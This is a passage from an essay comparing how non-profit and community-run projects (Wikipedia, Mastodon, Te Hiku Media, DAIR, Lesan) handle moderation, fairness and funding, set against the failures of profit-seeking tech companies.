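Wikipedia is the best-known large website without a profit goal. Donations pay for it, and volunteers write and moderate it. English Wikipedia receives roughly 5 million edits a month, too many for a single committee to read.

A program called ClueBot NG reverts obvious vandalism within seconds. Its volunteer developers set the threshold so that it wrongly reverts at most 0.1% of good edits. At that setting, it catches about 40% of vandalism. Suppose 7% of 100,000 edits are vandalism, close to the share researchers found in a 2010 sample. The program would remove 2,800 of the 7,000 bad edits and leave 4,200 for volunteers to find. It would also remove about 93 good edits, so about 97% of its reversions would be right.

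Meta also banned suspected fraudsters only when it was nearly certain of the fraud, but it let most of the other suspects keep advertising. On Wikipedia, by contrast, any reader can undo a bad edit. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found that when the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG stopped working for several periods in 2011, the typical time before somebody reverted a bad edit nearly doubled, but volunteers still caught up eventually. Wikipedia combines automation with human judgement at a scale that is unmanageable according to the industry view.

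Wikipedia's task is easier than Facebook's in important ways. Its editors all work on the same public article about a subject, and they can delete a claim simply because it has no source. Facebook can't ask people to cite sources when they joke with friends, and many of the harmful messages on Facebook are private.

Some failures common among profit-seeking companies are rare on Wikipedia. It sells no ads, so it has no revenue from scam ads to protect, and it earns nothing by keeping teenagers reading late at night. But its volunteers still have status and control over articles to defend. On the Croatian Wikipedia, a small group of administrators promoted far-right versions of history for about a decade and blocked editors who objected, as an inquiry for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the sites, confirmed in 2021. This happened without a profit motive, and the foundation's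 reluctance to interfere with volunteers helped it continue.

Wikipedia also has problems with fairness. Francesca Tripodi found in 2021 that fewer than a fifth of English Wikipedia's biographies were about women, but about a quarter of those that editors proposed to delete were. Many of the women whose biographies they proposed to delete met the site's standards for inclusion. The tools that protect articles can also drive people away. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia fell from about 51,000 in 2007 to 31,000 in 2013, and Halfaker and colleagues traced part of the decline to newcomers leaving after their well-meant edits were quickly rejected, often with the help of software.

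### Mastodon

Mastodon resembles Twitter but consists of thousands of separate servers, most of them run by volunteers who set their own rules. In 2023 David Thiel and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory collected about 325,000 posts from 25 of the largest servers over two days. They used PhotoDNA, software that recognises copies of known images of child sexual abuse, and found 112 matches, the first within about five minutes. They also found nearly 2,000 posts that used the 20 hashtags most associated with such material, though some of those posts may have been legal.

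The researchers said they had found more matches in two days than in all their earlier work on social media. The cause was a lack of tools rather than greed. Volunteers often lacked the scanning software that large companies had used for years, and they had no shared system for reporting what they found. Moderators on one server could block a post from another server but couldn't delete it. Thiel and DiResta recommended common tools that small servers could afford. That would be a real fix, and it would depend more on funding than on better motives.

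Profit-seeking companies have failed at this too. Earlier in 2023 the same research group found more than 40 known abuse images in a collection of about 100,000 tweets. Twitter's scanning software had stopped working properly, and the company repaired it after the researchers complained. Neither collection was a random sample, so we can't tell from the figures which service was safer. But they do show that a non-profit network can miss a harm that hardly anyone would defend and that existing software can detect.

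### Small projects run by communities

Gebru wants smaller projects whose goals come from the people they serve, rather than a Google that becomes a charity but keeps the same products. Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organisation she admires, began as a Māori radio station. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori phrases aloud, and about 2,500 of them recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build software that transcribes Māori speech, and later reported an accuracy of 92%.

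Te Hiku turned down an American company that wanted to buy recordings, and it lets others use its data only in ways that benefit Māori. That was a small sacrifice compared with Anthropic's, but Te Hiku had much less money to lose. Its staff could refuse because their goal was to revive the Māori language, and a sale to a company they didn't trust would have defeated that goal.

Gebru's own institute, DAIR, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from charitable foundations. Its researchers have used satellite images to trace how apartheid's segregated townships still shape South African cities, and have studied how to moderate posts about the war in Tigray, which depends heavily on knowledge of local slang and politics. They also support content moderators and other data workers who want to investigate their own working conditions. These projects examine harms that AI companies have little reason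 to measure, but DAIR mostly produces research, not products that could replace ChatGPT or Facebook.

One objection is that such projects don't serve billions of people. About 200,000 New Zealanders can hold a conversation in Māori, and software for them doesn't help someone in Peru who wants to understand a medical letter. A large company can offer one model in a hundred languages. Te Hiku also built on speech software that bigger organisations had developed, so small projects might still need some large ones.

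Gebru can reply that many small projects could together reach a lot of people. Te Hiku's language project received about NZ$13 million (roughly US$8 million) from the government over seven years. A project of that size for each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would cost about $56 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing alone at roughly $800 billion, so that much money is evidently available for AI. But many languages have too few speakers or recordings for the same method, and speech recognition is a far narrower tool than Claude.

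It is harder to say who would pay, because governments can cut grants and foundations have goals of their own. Lesan, a start-up whose founders include a researcher who later joined DAIR, stays independent of both by selling translation for Amharic and Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray. In 2021 its founders reported that human judges preferred its translations to those of Google and Microsoft. That advantage came from people who spoke the languages and had no larger market to distract them, not from the absence of a profit goal, since Lesan is a business. Gebru has complained that when a big company announces a model for hundreds of languages, investors tell start-ups like Lesan to give up before anyone has checked whether the big model works.
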